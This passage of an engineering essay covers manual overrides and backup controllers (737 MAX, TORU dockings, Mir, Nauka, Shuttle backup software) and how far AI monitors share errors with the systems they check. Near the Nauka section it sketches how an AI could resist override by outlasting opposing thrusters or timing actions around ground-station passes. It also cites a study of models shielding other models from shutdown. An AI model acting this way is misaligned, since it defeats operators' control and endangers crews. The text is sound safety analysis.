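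The flight data partly support the American view. The captain did not fully trim the aircraft before the crew cut the motor's power, and someone apparently restored the power later. Four months earlier, the FAA had ordered that the flight manual include the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. A slower aircraft would also have had smaller loads on its tail. Another crew had already landed a MAX after repeated MCAS activations, so recovery was sometimes possible.

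The Ethiopian side can point out that the aircraft had no fault before take-off, as the country's transport minister stressed in a report by the state news agency (ENA, 2022). The pilots also found the right procedure quickly, using the cutout switches after only two MCAS activations, whereas the captain of Lion Air 610 fought more than 20 without using them. But the procedure then required the Ethiopian pilots to trim by hand, and the wheel did not work. Leaving the switches in cutout would have kept MCAS off but given them no way to trim the nose up.

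The word "unrecoverable" is too strong for the first activation, when the electric trim still worked. It may be accurate for the moment when the pilots found they could not turn the wheel. The US objections are strongest for the period between those two points, but they do little to justify the design. The NTSB had found in 2019 that Boeing relied on pilots to react in ways that none of the three crews did. When a design requires users to complete several steps in the right order within seconds, it is partly responsible if they fail.

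### A smaller role for MCAS

The worldwide grounding of the MAX lasted 20 months. In a statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing described three changes to the software. MCAS would turn on only if both vanes agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter with the control column. Boeing also promised to update the manuals and pilot training.

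Because the computer compares the two vanes, MCAS no longer depends on a single sensor. A disagreement shows that one vane is wrong but not which one, so the computer has to leave MCAS off. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS in nearly all conditions. The comparison would not catch a fault that affected both vanes equally, but the other two changes would still limit its effect.

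The limit on MCAS's authority does the most to help a crew take over. Pulling on the column should now be enough, even if they have no idea what is wrong, whereas the old design required them to recognise the problem, trim repeatedly and perhaps find the cutout switches. In effect, the limit keeps the aircraft within its recoverable set after a false activation. Boeing's claim that the changes would stop the conditions of the Lion Air accident from "ever happening again" is a manufacturer's prediction, but the reasoning behind the limit is sound.

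An AI system that steers a ship would be difficult to restrict in the same way. MCAS had a narrow job that it could do with small movements of the stabiliser. A navigation system may need full rudder to avoid a collision, even though using it at the wrong moment can cause one. Designers could limit the rudder angle at high speed or in narrow channels, but each limit would also reduce the system's ability to avoid an accident.

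## The International Space Station: taking over an arriving ship and failing to stop a docked one

When the pilots of a 737 MAX cut power to the trim motor, they stopped MCAS but could no longer use the motor themselves. A cosmonaut who takes over an uncrewed cargo ship approaching the International Space Station can still use its thrusters, because the override replaces only the part of the system that determines where the ship should go. The station had no such override in July 2021, when the thrusters on a newly docked module, Nauka, fired by mistake. Flight controllers could only push back with other thrusters, and the station turned one and a half times.

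### Steering a cargo ship from inside the station

Russia's Progress cargo ships normally dock automatically. A radio system called Kurs measures the ship's position and speed relative to the station, and the ship's computer uses these measurements to fire the thrusters. If Kurs fails, a cosmonaut can steer the ship by remote control with a system called TORU, whose control panel is in Zvezda, the Russian service module.

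The cosmonaut watches video from a camera on the front of the ship, which shows much the same view a pilot on board would have. One hand controller moves the ship in a straight line in any direction, and the other rotates it. The commands travel by radio, and the ship responds in less than a second. An operator who sees no immediate reaction may push harder and then have to correct too large a movement, so TORU operators make small inputs and wait for each to take effect. The delay matters more at higher speeds, because in one second a ship closing at 3 metres per second covers 3 metres, while one closing at 10 centimetres per second hardly moves.

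The ship still has to send the pictures, receive the commands, fire the right thrusters and keep its own power on. TORU is therefore independent of Kurs but still relies on the ship's thrusters, electronics and radio. If a thruster jammed open, the cosmonaut would have the same trouble as the automatic system.

### March 2026: a takeover with two days' notice

Progress MS-33, which NASA calls Progress 94, took off on 22 March 2026. One of its two Kurs antennas did not deploy, and The Times of Central Asia's *Cargo Spacecraft Docks at Space Station After Baikonur Lift-Off* (2026) reports that attempts to fix it in flight failed. The day after launch, the station's commander, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, and his crewmate Sergei Mikaev set up TORU and trained on it. According to NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026), Kud-Sverchkov then docked the ship by hand at 9:40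 a.m. US Eastern time on 24 March, six minutes later than planned.

NASA had expected the ship to fly itself to within 200 metres of the station. Kud-Sverchkov told the news agency TASS, in an interview that appears in Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Командир МКС рассказал, как прошла ручная стыковка корабля «Прогресс» со станцией* (2026), that the ship hovered 180 metres away and Mission Control allowed him to take over. He said it responded clearly to the hand controllers, almost as the simulator on the ground had.

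This takeover avoided most of the difficulties that remote operators of ships at sea face. Kud-Sverchkov had known for two days that he might have to steer, he was already at the controls, and the ship was holding still when he took authority. Hovering was a fallback state, so if he had needed another minute to get his bearings, the docking would only have been a minute later. The success shows that TORU works, but not how well a cosmonaut would do if Kurs failed without warning while the ship was approaching the station.

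Cosmonauts also train for that. On 13 August 2026, Sergey Teteryatnikov and his backup, Arutyun Kiviryan, each took an exam on a TORU simulator. According to Rambler's *Космонавты миссии Crew-13 отработали ручную стыковку "Прогресса" с МКС* (2026), they had to complete four dockings at different ports, some in sunlight and some in shadow, while instructors introduced faults that they had to recognise, report and deal with.

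There may have been a more recent manual docking. Spaceflight Now's *Russian Progress cargo ship arrives at International Space Station* (2026) reports that Progress MS-35 docked automatically on 19 September 2026, with Pyotr Dubrov and Anna Kikina standing by to take control. But Kommersant's *«Прогресс МС-35» привез на МКС пульт управления роботом для открытого космоса*, citing a TASS report on the Russian space agency's broadcast, says the ship docked manually with TORU. Kommersant gives the wrong month for the launch and Spaceflight Now gets the ship's number wrong, so neither article is clearly more reliable. MS-33 is therefore the latest use of TORU on which American and Russian accounts agree.

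### June 1997: Progress M-34 hits Mir

Vasily Tsibliev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, was also steering Progress M-34 by hand when it crashed into the station on 25 June 1997. He was testing a cheaper docking method, not responding to a fault. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Kurs came from Ukraine and had become too expensive for Russia, which began using TORU for Progress dockings instead.

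Flight controllers had switched off the Kurs radar for the test because they suspected it had spoiled the camera picture in an earlier attempt. This left Tsibliev without continuous readings of distance and closing speed, so he had to judge both mainly from how large Mir looked on his screen, where the station was hard to see against the clouds below. His crewmates looked for the approaching ship through the windows so they could measure its distance with a hand-held rangefinder, but they saw it very late. Tsibliev braked when he realised how fast the ship was coming, but it could not stop in time.

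Tsibliev's lack of recent practice may have contributed. He had a reputation as one of the best TORU operators, but he had last trained on a simulator four months earlier, before his launch, and Mir did not have one. Kud-Sverchkov, by contrast, practised the day before his docking. Valery Ryumin, who managed the Russian side of the joint programme with NASA, seemed to accept that the plan was open to criticism when he told a NASA review that one could "debate the way this experiment was conducted" (Ryumin, 1997, *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR*).

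As far as anyone has established, the override channel worked and Tsibliev's commands reached the ship. But he had less data about the ship's movement than the automatic system would have had. Switching off Kurs meant that a fault in the automatic system's instruments could not mislead him too, but he had no equally good instruments to use instead.

A cosmonaut was using the manual docking system when the supply craft hit Mir, but the first reports got this almost backwards. On the day of the crash, the Los Angeles Times' *Space Station Mir Is Rammed by Supply Craft* blamed an apparent malfunction of the docking system and quoted American experts who thought it had no manual override.

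The collision made a hole in Mir's Spektr module, and the station began to lose air. Tsibliev's crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and the American astronaut Michael Foale, cut cables so they could seal off the module. This saved the station but, according to SpaceNews, left it with only about half its power.

Mir was also spinning. According to NASA, Foale estimated how fast by holding his thumb up to a window and timing the stars as they moved past. He and Lazutkin radioed the estimate to Moscow, where controllers fired Mir's engines and stopped the spin, though not perfectly. A rough estimate was good enough because the cargo ship had hit Mir once and was no longer pushing it.

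### 29 July 2021: Nauka turns the station

Nauka, a Russian laboratory module of about 20 tonnes, docked with Zvezda after an eight-day flight. A little over three hours later, Pyotr Dubrov and Oleg Novitsky were in Zvezda preparing to open the hatch when Nauka's thrusters started firing.

*Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* puts the firing at 12:45 p.m. US Eastern time. This is probably a few minutes late, since in another timeline controllers lost control of the station's attitude, or orientation, at 12:42 and regained it at 1:29. That interval matches the 47 minutes without attitude control reported in Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021). The 47 minutes include the time controllers took to stop the rotation after Nauka's thrusters stopped, so they don't show how long the thrusters fired.

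NASA's figure for the rotation changed much more. NASA first estimated 45 degrees (Bateman, 2021), but Zebulon Scoville, the flight director in charge in Houston that day, later said in an interview that this was wrong. According to the NZ Herald's account, the station turned about 540 degrees, or one and a half revolutions, and stopped upside down. It then turned 180 degrees the other way to return to its normal position. NASA confirmed the 540-degree figure on 3 August.

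The station turned slowly. If the 540 degrees took all 47 minutes, it averaged about 11 degrees per minute, less than twice the speed of a clock's minute hand, though it must have turned faster at its peak. The station is 109 metres long and weighs more than 400 tonnes, and its solar panels and antennas have to point the right way. Scoville declared a "spacecraft emergency", the first in seven years, according to NewsNation's *International Space Station backflips in space after ‘spacecraft emergency’* (2021).

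Russia attributed the firing to a software error, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude*. Nauka's thrusters fired in a direction that would have moved it away from the station, as a module might do after a failed docking. The software apparently did not take into account that Nauka had docked successfully.

### Gyroscopes, Zvezda and a Progress

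The station normally holds its attitude with four large gyroscopes, which can turn it without using propellant. They can absorb only a limited amount of rotation, so thrusters have to do the rest. Business Insider describes a tug of war between Nauka and the gyroscopes, while Scoville described a "force fight" between the thrusters on Nauka and those on Zvezda. These were probably two stages of the same struggle. Controllers first fired Zvezda's engines, then switched to a docked Progress cargo ship.

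Scoville said of the contest that "the ISS brought a knife to a gun fight". Russia's official statement played down the incident, as did NASA officials at first, although Kathy Lueders, the head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, called it "a pretty exciting hour". The later figure of 540 degrees supports Scoville's blunter description.

Nauka's thrusters appear to have stopped because they ran out of propellant. If so, nobody overrode Nauka. Controllers regained command of the station's attitude through Zvezda and the Progress, which limited how fast the station turned while Nauka was firing and then brought it to rest.

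### A command link that was out of reach

Neither the crew in the adjoining Zvezda module nor the controllers in Houston could switch off Nauka's thrusters. Nauka could reportedly receive commands only from ground stations in Russia, and the ISS would not pass over them for about another 70 minutes. By the time it did, it had been back under control for more than 20 minutes.

A spacecraft in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and is within range of a ground station for perhaps ten minutes at a time. If every orbit includes one ten-minute pass, a fault at a random moment has a one in nine chance of happening during a pass. Otherwise, controllers wait 40 minutes on average, and up to 80, before they can send anything. The real gaps can be longer because the Earth turns under the orbit and some orbits miss a given country.

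In the inequality for a successful override, this wait counts towards $T_{\text{transfer}}$. Detecting the fault sooner or having a better command ready does not shorten it. An uncrewed ship at sea with patchy satellite coverage has the same problem, although its outages are harder to predict. A spacecraft's controllers know its passes in advance, so they can at least schedule risky operations for when they have a link.

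Nauka's thrusters could still fire after docking, when the module no longer needed to manoeuvre. One solution would be to have the docking mechanism close the propellant valves or disconnect their power, and to require a separate command to reverse this. The thrusters would then stay off even if controllers had no link to the module. Disconnecting a drone boat's engine before towing it out of a harbour is the same precaution. However, a module that has just docked may need its thrusters to back away if the connection is faulty. Controllers would have to decide when an accidental firing had become the greater risk.

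Another solution would be a command cable from the station, which the crew could use anywhere in orbit. The day after the incident, Russia reported that Nauka had a reliable internal command interface and a power connection to the station. It is unclear from the statement whether the crew could have used either to stop the thrusters.

### Replacing a controller or overpowering it

A second controller can enter the chain by five routes, and only one of them, opposing the first controller with other actuators, leaves the first in full command of its own. TORU gives the cosmonaut the ship's thrusters and takes them away from the automatic system, so the strength of those thrusters doesn't affect which of the two controls the ship. The station used other thrusters to oppose Nauka's, so their relative strength mattered a great deal.

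Suppose that a faulty module turns a station with a constant torque, or turning force, $\tau_1$, for a time $t_1$. Other thrusters begin to oppose it at the same moment with a torque $\tau_2$. If $\tau_2$ is smaller, the station comes to rest only when

$$\tau_2 t_2 = \tau_1 t_1$$

where $t_2$ is how long the opposing thrusters have fired. If they are half as strong as the module's and the module fires for ten minutes, they need to fire for 20. The station turns faster and faster for the first ten minutes, and it keeps turning the same way as it slows down over the next ten. It then has to turn back to its proper attitude. Weaker thrusters can therefore win, but only if they outlast the stronger ones, and only if the station can tolerate the rotation in the meantime.

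Both sides use up propellant, and the station may need what it loses to raise its orbit or avoid debris. The opposing thrust also puts a load on the structure. If two sets of thrusters at different places on the station balanced each other, the station would not turn, but the joints between them would be under strain for as long as both kept firing. A steady attitude would therefore not be reliable evidence that the station was safe.

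Controllers were fortunate that Nauka carried limited propellant and had already used some on the way. A merchant ship can carry enough fuel to run its engine for weeks, so a crew cannot expect to hold the ship back with bow thrusters or a tug until the fuel runs out. Pushing against the engine might keep the ship off a reef for a few minutes while someone walks to the engine room. It mainly gains time for another route, and on Nauka the only other route was 70 minutes away.

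Nauka was faulty, and its software did not react to what Zvezda and the Progress were doing. An AI system trying to keep control of a spacecraft could save its propellant until the opposing thrusters had used theirs, or wait to fire until just after a pass over the ground station. It might also defeat TORU, because the ship's own computer has to carry out the cosmonaut's commands. Valves that close mechanically at docking would be harder to defeat, if the system could not reopen them.

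## The Space Shuttle's backup computer and whether two systems make the same mistakes

A cosmonaut using TORU takes over from a cargo ship's automatic pilot. The Space Shuttle, the reusable spaceplane that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011, could not rely on a human in the same way, because the pilots' sticks worked only through the flight computers. If the software failed during launch or re-entry, only other software could fly the ship. NASA therefore had different programmers write a backup program, which the crew could switch to by pressing a button.

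The backup would help only if it did not fail at the same time as the primary program. Experiments since the 1980s have found that separately written programs share failures far more often than chance would predict. AI models do too, which matters if one is supposed to correct another.

### Four computers with the same program

The Shuttle carried five flight computers of the same type. During launch and re-entry, four of them ran identical copies of IBM's primary software. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) explains that NASA used four because it wanted the Shuttle to keep working normally after one failure and to return safely after another. It takes three computers for two to outvote a faulty one, so the Shuttle needed four at the start to have three left after the first failure.

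Voting protects against broken hardware. If a memory chip fails in one computer, its answers differ from those of the other three, which outvote it. But all four computers run the same program, so an error in it makes them calculate the same wrong answer from the same data. Voting can't detect such an error, and adding more computers with the same program would not have helped.

NASA could not rule out such an error by testing. Two of its engineers, Humphrey and Price, noted that the primary software for the first flight had more than 400,000 words of code and that trying every combination of its decision points would take more than 10,000 years of computer time. An accompanying paper by Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, describes how the backup came about. NASA had originally given the fifth computer only nonessential tasks. A review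 panel objected that the method for keeping the four computers in step was complex and that the pilots had no direct manual control. Apollo also had a digital computer, but its crew could bypass the electronics and fire the thrusters directly.

NASA's engineers believed that the primary software already contained every practical internal safeguard. A complete second version, written by programmers with no contact with the first team, would have cost too much and duplicated functions that a backup did not need. NASA instead chose a smaller program from a contractor in another state, Rockwell in California. Humphrey and Price describe Rockwell's programmers as only partly isolated from IBM's.

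The first version of the backup software, for gliding tests in the atmosphere, had about 12,000 words and was meant to keep the ship steady long enough for the crew to bail out. For orbital flights, the backup also had to navigate, and it grew to almost 100,000 words. NASA had expected to remove the backup after the test flights but kept it because reports of errors in the primary software were declining only gradually.

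### Following the primary's data

Software that started from scratch halfway through a launch would have no estimate of the ship's position or speed, so the fifth computer did its own calculations throughout launch and re-entry. It read the sensor data that the primary computers requested, along with some of their output.

The backup computer's software sent no data to the primary computers, so an error in the backup could not spread to them. The backup did need a small amount of data from the primary computers to stay in step with them. It took a vote among the four copies of this data and checked that the result was reasonable. If a batch of sensor data arrived outside its expected time window, the backup stopped reading from that group of connections, in case the primary computer in charge of them was faulty.

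Because of these precautions, a failing primary could leave the backup without fresh data. The backup then had to extrapolate the ship's position and speed from its last good readings, and its estimate soon became unreliable. Under the rules in *Data Processing System Principles and Interfaces*, a Shuttle training workbook, crews could not engage a backup that had been out of step for more than 10 seconds during most of the launch, or 45 seconds during re-entry. These limits were rough estimates. Astronauts trained to decide quickly whether to engage the backup, since waiting could leave them unable to use it even if the ship was still recoverable.

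### One press of a button

The commander and the pilot each had a button on their stick to engage the backup, a fifth computer. Pressing it halted all four primary computers and, as NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* describes, transferred the necessary data connections, sensors, actuators and displays to the backup. According to the *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook*, separate switching hardware prevented the backup from sending commands over the flight-critical connections until the crew engaged it.

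Garman wrote that a crew could not switch back from the backup to the primary. This prevented the kind of back-and-forth seen on the USS John S. McCain, but it also made a mistaken press permanent. When engaged, the backup read the current state of the equipment before sending commands so that it would not jolt the control surfaces. This avoided the McCain's other problem, in which the rudders swung as control moved.

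The crew had to engage the backup if all four primary computers stopped, if those computers fell so far out of step that each was working alone, or if the crew lost control of the ship. If they lost control in the first 90 seconds of a launch, they had to engage it immediately, because engineers believed nobody could steer the ship by hand while the air pressure on it was so high. After that, they could first try flying manually through the primary software.

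The backup could do less than the system it replaced. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), it contained only the software for the critical phases of a mission. It had no automatic landing mode and could not fly some emergency returns. The button for engaging it did not always work. If one particular electrical supply failed, the fifth computer could not detect that the crew had pressed the button. If another failed, the computers could not tell which of them was the backup, and both programs would ignore the request. The crew had cue cards with instructions not to engage the backup in either case.

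No crew ever engaged the backup in flight. Chevers wrote after the early missions that it "has never been required to demonstrate its capability", and that NASA had dropped a plan to try it in orbit. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) repeats the claim for later flights, citing the Shuttle's flight log. The evidence for all 135 missions is an account by the astronaut Mike Mullane on Amazing Stories.

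This record is good evidence that the primary software was reliable, but it provides almost no evidence about the backup. Some faults in the backup would have stayed hidden until a crew engaged it. For example, it did not use its transmitters for the flight-critical connections before then, so a broken transmitter would have gone unnoticed. Most of the early test cases also came from the primary system's normal range of conditions, although a crew would engage the backup only after a massive failure. Engineers added 37 test runs under extreme conditions before the first orbital flight.

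### The launch that the backup stopped

On Friday 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first Shuttle was due to lift off, the backup failed to synchronise with the primary software. NASA called off the launch. The primary had been running without trouble for almost 30 hours, so the engineers first assumed the backup was at fault.

The error was in the primary system. When NASA switched on the first of its four computers, the software used the current time to calculate when its repeating tasks should start, so that they would be in step with the ship's telemetry. Four computers reading their own clocks would get very slightly different times, so the software normally took the time from the top of a queue of scheduled tasks, which was identical in all four. If the queue was empty, as it should have been on the first computer, the software used the clock instead.

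But the queue was not empty, because about two years earlier programmers had added a subroutine that put an entry in it. A year later, they lengthened a delay in the subroutine to solve an unrelated problem. From then on, the first computer had a 1 in 67 chance of treating a time slightly in the future as the present. When it did, the calculated start time seemed to have passed already, and the software began nearly all its tasks one cycle late.

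One exception was the task that collected commands from Mission Control. It ran on time, one cycle earlier than everything else. The backup detected this data outside the expected time window and, as its designers had intended, stopped reading two of the four main groups of connections.

NASA restarted the computers that night, the timing error disappeared, and the Shuttle flew on Sunday 12 April. IBM's analysts found the full explanation about eight hours after the launch. The same fault had apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months earlier, but a fault like this is easy to dismiss because it disappears on the next attempt.

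Chevers rightly argues that the backup had correctly detected an anomaly, but the engineers could not tell from the disagreement which system was wrong, and they guessed incorrectly. Although NASA could take two days to find out on the launch pad, a crew halfway through a launch would have had seconds. Comparing two angle-of-attack vanes on a 737 MAX has the same limitation, since it can show that the vanes disagree but not which one is wrong.

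According to Chevers, the Shuttle could have flown safely with the timing error. The launch stopped because of the connection between the two systems, which had been hard to design. The primary software ran urgent tasks first and let others wait, whereas the backup gave every task a fixed slot. IBM had made the primary's schedule more regular so that the backup could follow it, but had left a few tasks unchanged. Garman reports that people on the project still argued about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall, because it also made the system more complex.

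### What the two programs had in common

The primary and backup programs came from different companies and ran on different operating systems. But their programmers worked from the same requirements, used the same language and compiler, and wrote for the same type of computer. Until the crew engaged the backup, it also depended on the primary to fetch its sensor data.

Chevers reports that engineers saved money by reusing data from the primary system when they checked the backup. In one test case, the two systems' results agreed closely, and both were wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but nobody could have found it by comparing the two programs. The backup team did more independent analysis after that.

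NASA has gone further with Orion, its newer crew capsule. According to *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)*, the capsule's backup uses different hardware, a different operating system and a different compiler from the primary, and shares no software libraries with it. These measures deal with faults in the tools and hardware, but they would not help if two groups of programmers misread the same requirement or found the same calculation difficult.

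### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming means running several separately written versions of a program and voting on their outputs. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped propose it, conjectured that programmers working independently would rarely make errors that coincide. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested the stricter claim that the failures of such programs are statistically independent.

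Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more inputs, chosen to resemble real use. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that six of the programs never failed and that the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But the programs failed on the same inputs so often that Knight and Leveson could reject, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the hypothesis that they failed independently. With three versions voting, the average failure rate fell to 0.004 per cent, an improvement of about 17 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates,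 the improvement would have been several hundred times.

The programs failed on the same inputs because those inputs led them through calculations that were easy to get wrong in more than one way. The faults behind these shared failures were often different, and sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. Copying does not explain the failures, since every correlated failure involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student with none.

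### The objections and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. They said it had used a casual development process and too little testing, so the result reflected poor programming rather than N-version programming itself. A more rigorous process at UCLA had produced six versions with 82 known faults before acceptance, and only two of those faults were identical.

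Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong approach, because voting compares outputs and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not published an analysis of whether their programs' failures were independent. The students had already done their own testing before their programs faced the 200 test cases, which were an entry requirement for the experiment. The students' programs also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

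The critics also thought that a six-page specification left little room for programmers to differ. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA's 64-page specification left even less, because it prescribed algorithms and the intermediate results each version had to produce. Voting on intermediate results catches errors earlier, but it forces the versions to work in the same way.

The reply's main support is a replication by a NASA-led group that included Kelly. The group collected the same kind of data from 20 programs, written at four universities with a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The evidence still comes from small programs written by students. Knight and Leveson did not claim to know how widely it applies, and they recommended only that nobody rely on N-version programming for extremely high reliability on the assumption that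 failures are independent.

Joseph objected that if two of three versions fail but give different wrong answers, the vote produces no majority and therefore no wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this standard, a program that always refused to answer would be perfectly reliable. Their reply holds for a spacecraft like the Shuttle during launch, which needs an answer, but a ship in open water may be able to stop and wait for a person. If the ship has a safe fallback state, a disagreement between two controllers is useful even when neither can be trusted, and the dangerous failures are those in which both make the same mistake.

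### If one failure in ten is shared

Suppose that a controller and its backup each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

demands. Now suppose that a fraction $s$ of each system's failures come from causes that disable both. If $p$ is the failure rate of each system, the probability that both fail is approximately

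$$P_{\text{both}} = s\,p + \left[(1-s)\,p\right]^2$$

The first part is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that unrelated failures happen together. If $p$ is one in 1,000 and $s$ is one in ten, the first is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million.

| Fraction of failures shared | How often both systems fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 demands |
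| 1 in 1,000 | Once in about 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | Once in about 91,000 |
| 1 in 10 | Once in about 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 | Once in about 2,000 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, the pair fails a tenth as often as a single system, but a hundred times as often as it would if the two systems failed independently. Making both systems ten times more reliable would make the pair only about ten times more reliable, instead of a hundred. Halving the shared fraction helps as much as halving the failure rate of both systems.

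Knight and Leveson's averages suggest roughly what fraction is realistic. Three voting versions fail whenever at least two of them fail, so an average trio must fail between one and three times as often as an average pair fails together. The joint failure rate for a pair is therefore about 2 to 6 per cent of the average program's failure rate. One in ten is somewhat pessimistic for the students' programs, but it is the right order of magnitude.

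### AI agents repeat the experiment

AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help, have made separate versions easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent system, AI model and programming language, drawn from five systems, 23 models and three languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests, and the researchers ran those on a million random inputs.

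Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. These failures clustered in a few kinds of error, many of which the researchers traced to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Changing the programming language or the agent system did not remove the overlap.

Voting also helped less than it did for the 1986 programs, reducing failures about threefold instead of seventeenfold. An average program failed 387 times in a million and an average trio 131 times. If each of the 429 coincidences had affected just two programs, the average trio would have failed about once in a million, so many coincidences must have affected a large share of the 48 programs. By the same reasoning as before, an average pair failed together at between 11 and 34 per cent of the rate of an average program. Assuming that one failure in ten is shared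 would therefore have been slightly optimistic for these AI-written programs.

The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because Ron and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly instead of imitating real use. Where the specification is ambiguous, a program may also count as wrong merely because it implements a different interpretation from the reference program. Ambiguity would still be a problem for a ship, because both controllers could implement the same wrong interpretation of a right-of-way rule.

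Ron and colleagues are more positive. They point out that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures, and conclude that voting is a useful engineering strategy. Voting did reduce failures on average. However, two flawless programs will always outvote a faulty third, so some of those trios had no failures because their individual programs were good, and voting would have added little.

A broader experiment had similar results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction. For each pair of programs, it compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. For example, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests would be expected to share one failure by chance.

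The programs failed on the same problems far more often than independent programs would have. Voting among five versions raised the proportion of problems solved completely from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent failures would have allowed roughly 0.95. Voting therefore achieved 44 per cent of the possible gain, and less than 30 per cent when all the versions came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the instructions. A company that uses a second copy of the same model as a checker, with different instructions, therefore gets little of the protection it may expect.

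### Models that judge other models

An AI model can also check another model's answers or proposed actions. A safety monitor could assess whether a navigation system's planned turn looks safe and engage a backup if it does not. This works only if the monitor recognises mistakes that the controller has failed to avoid.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Excluding questions that either model answered correctly keeps two accurate models from seeming similar just because both are often right. On a question with four options, models that picked among the three wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

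The errors were correlated, and substantially more so between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. They were also more correlated between accurate models. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones seem to become more alike. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, so any competent model is more likely to choose them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this. The reason makes little difference for an override, because a monitor that would make the same mistake will let it through.

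*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) explicitly connects similarity between models to oversight. Its measure of similarity also uses agreement on correct answers and the probabilities that models assign to the options. In one part of the study, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 27B judged dozens of models on about 8,700 items each. The judged models ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Using one judge across this range lets researchers compare the score it gave each model with how closely that model resembles the judge.

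At sea, the danger is greatest in unusual scenes. In the Norwegian harbour tests, vision-language models recognised fires well but often failed to understand a diver's flag. If one such model steered a ferry and another monitored it, both might miss the flag, and the ferry would pass over the divers without a warning from the monitor. The pair would still score very well in a test on ordinary harbour scenes. An approving authority would learn more from how often the monitor catches the controller's actual mistakes, particularly in rare situations, than from the accuracy of each model on its own.

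Having different developers and sensors for the two systems should reduce the number of mistakes they share. A monitor that uses radar may detect an obstacle that the controller's camera misses, though radar cannot read a flag.

### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

A monitor may also be much less capable than the system it watches. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the abilities of both the monitor and the system. They tried their approach on a version of Nim, a simple mathematical game, and then had AI models play four oversight games: Mafia (a party game in which players try to identify hidden opponents), Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

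The researchers rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about ten points for each one the opponent scores. They also analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one in turn. They calculated that oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

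These numbers come from a theory fitted to games, so a ship's monitor would not succeed at exactly these rates. The difference between games may be more useful. With the same gap in general ability, the weaker side succeeded more than five times as often in Debate as in Wargames, so the task designers give a monitor can matter a great deal. Checking whether a ship is getting too close to a rock is probably easier than judging whether a complicated route through traffic is the best one.

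Unlike the Shuttle and the voting experiments, the oversight games also have an opponent. The Shuttle's primary software was not trying to deceive its backup, and Knight and Leveson chose their inputs without regard to where the programs would fail. A controller trying to keep control could look for situations where its monitor fails. A monitor that fails on one random case in 1,000 might then fail every time it mattered, and the arithmetic for shared accidental failures would no longer apply.

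A monitor might also protect the controller instead of overriding it. In a 2026 study, AI models acted to protect other models from shutdown. If a ship's monitor did this, it could recognise the danger and still not intervene, so testing whether the two systems make the same mistakes would not reveal the problem.

The Shuttle's backup did not have to assess the primary software's decisions in this way. It was about a quarter of the primary's size and only had to keep up with the flight, while the crew decided when to engage it. An uncrewed ship may have no one who can decide in time, in which case a machine would have to make the switch. One option is Simplex, in which a simple controller takes over from a more capable one.

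## Simplex: a simple controller that overrides an AI controller

In Simplex, a capable but unverified main controller normally controls the ship. It may be an AI system, a complicated conventional program or a human pilot. The backup is a simple controller that engineers have shown to be safe by proof or thorough testing. A small program called the decision module checks at short intervals whether the backup could still bring the ship to safety, and switches control to the backup just before it would be too late.

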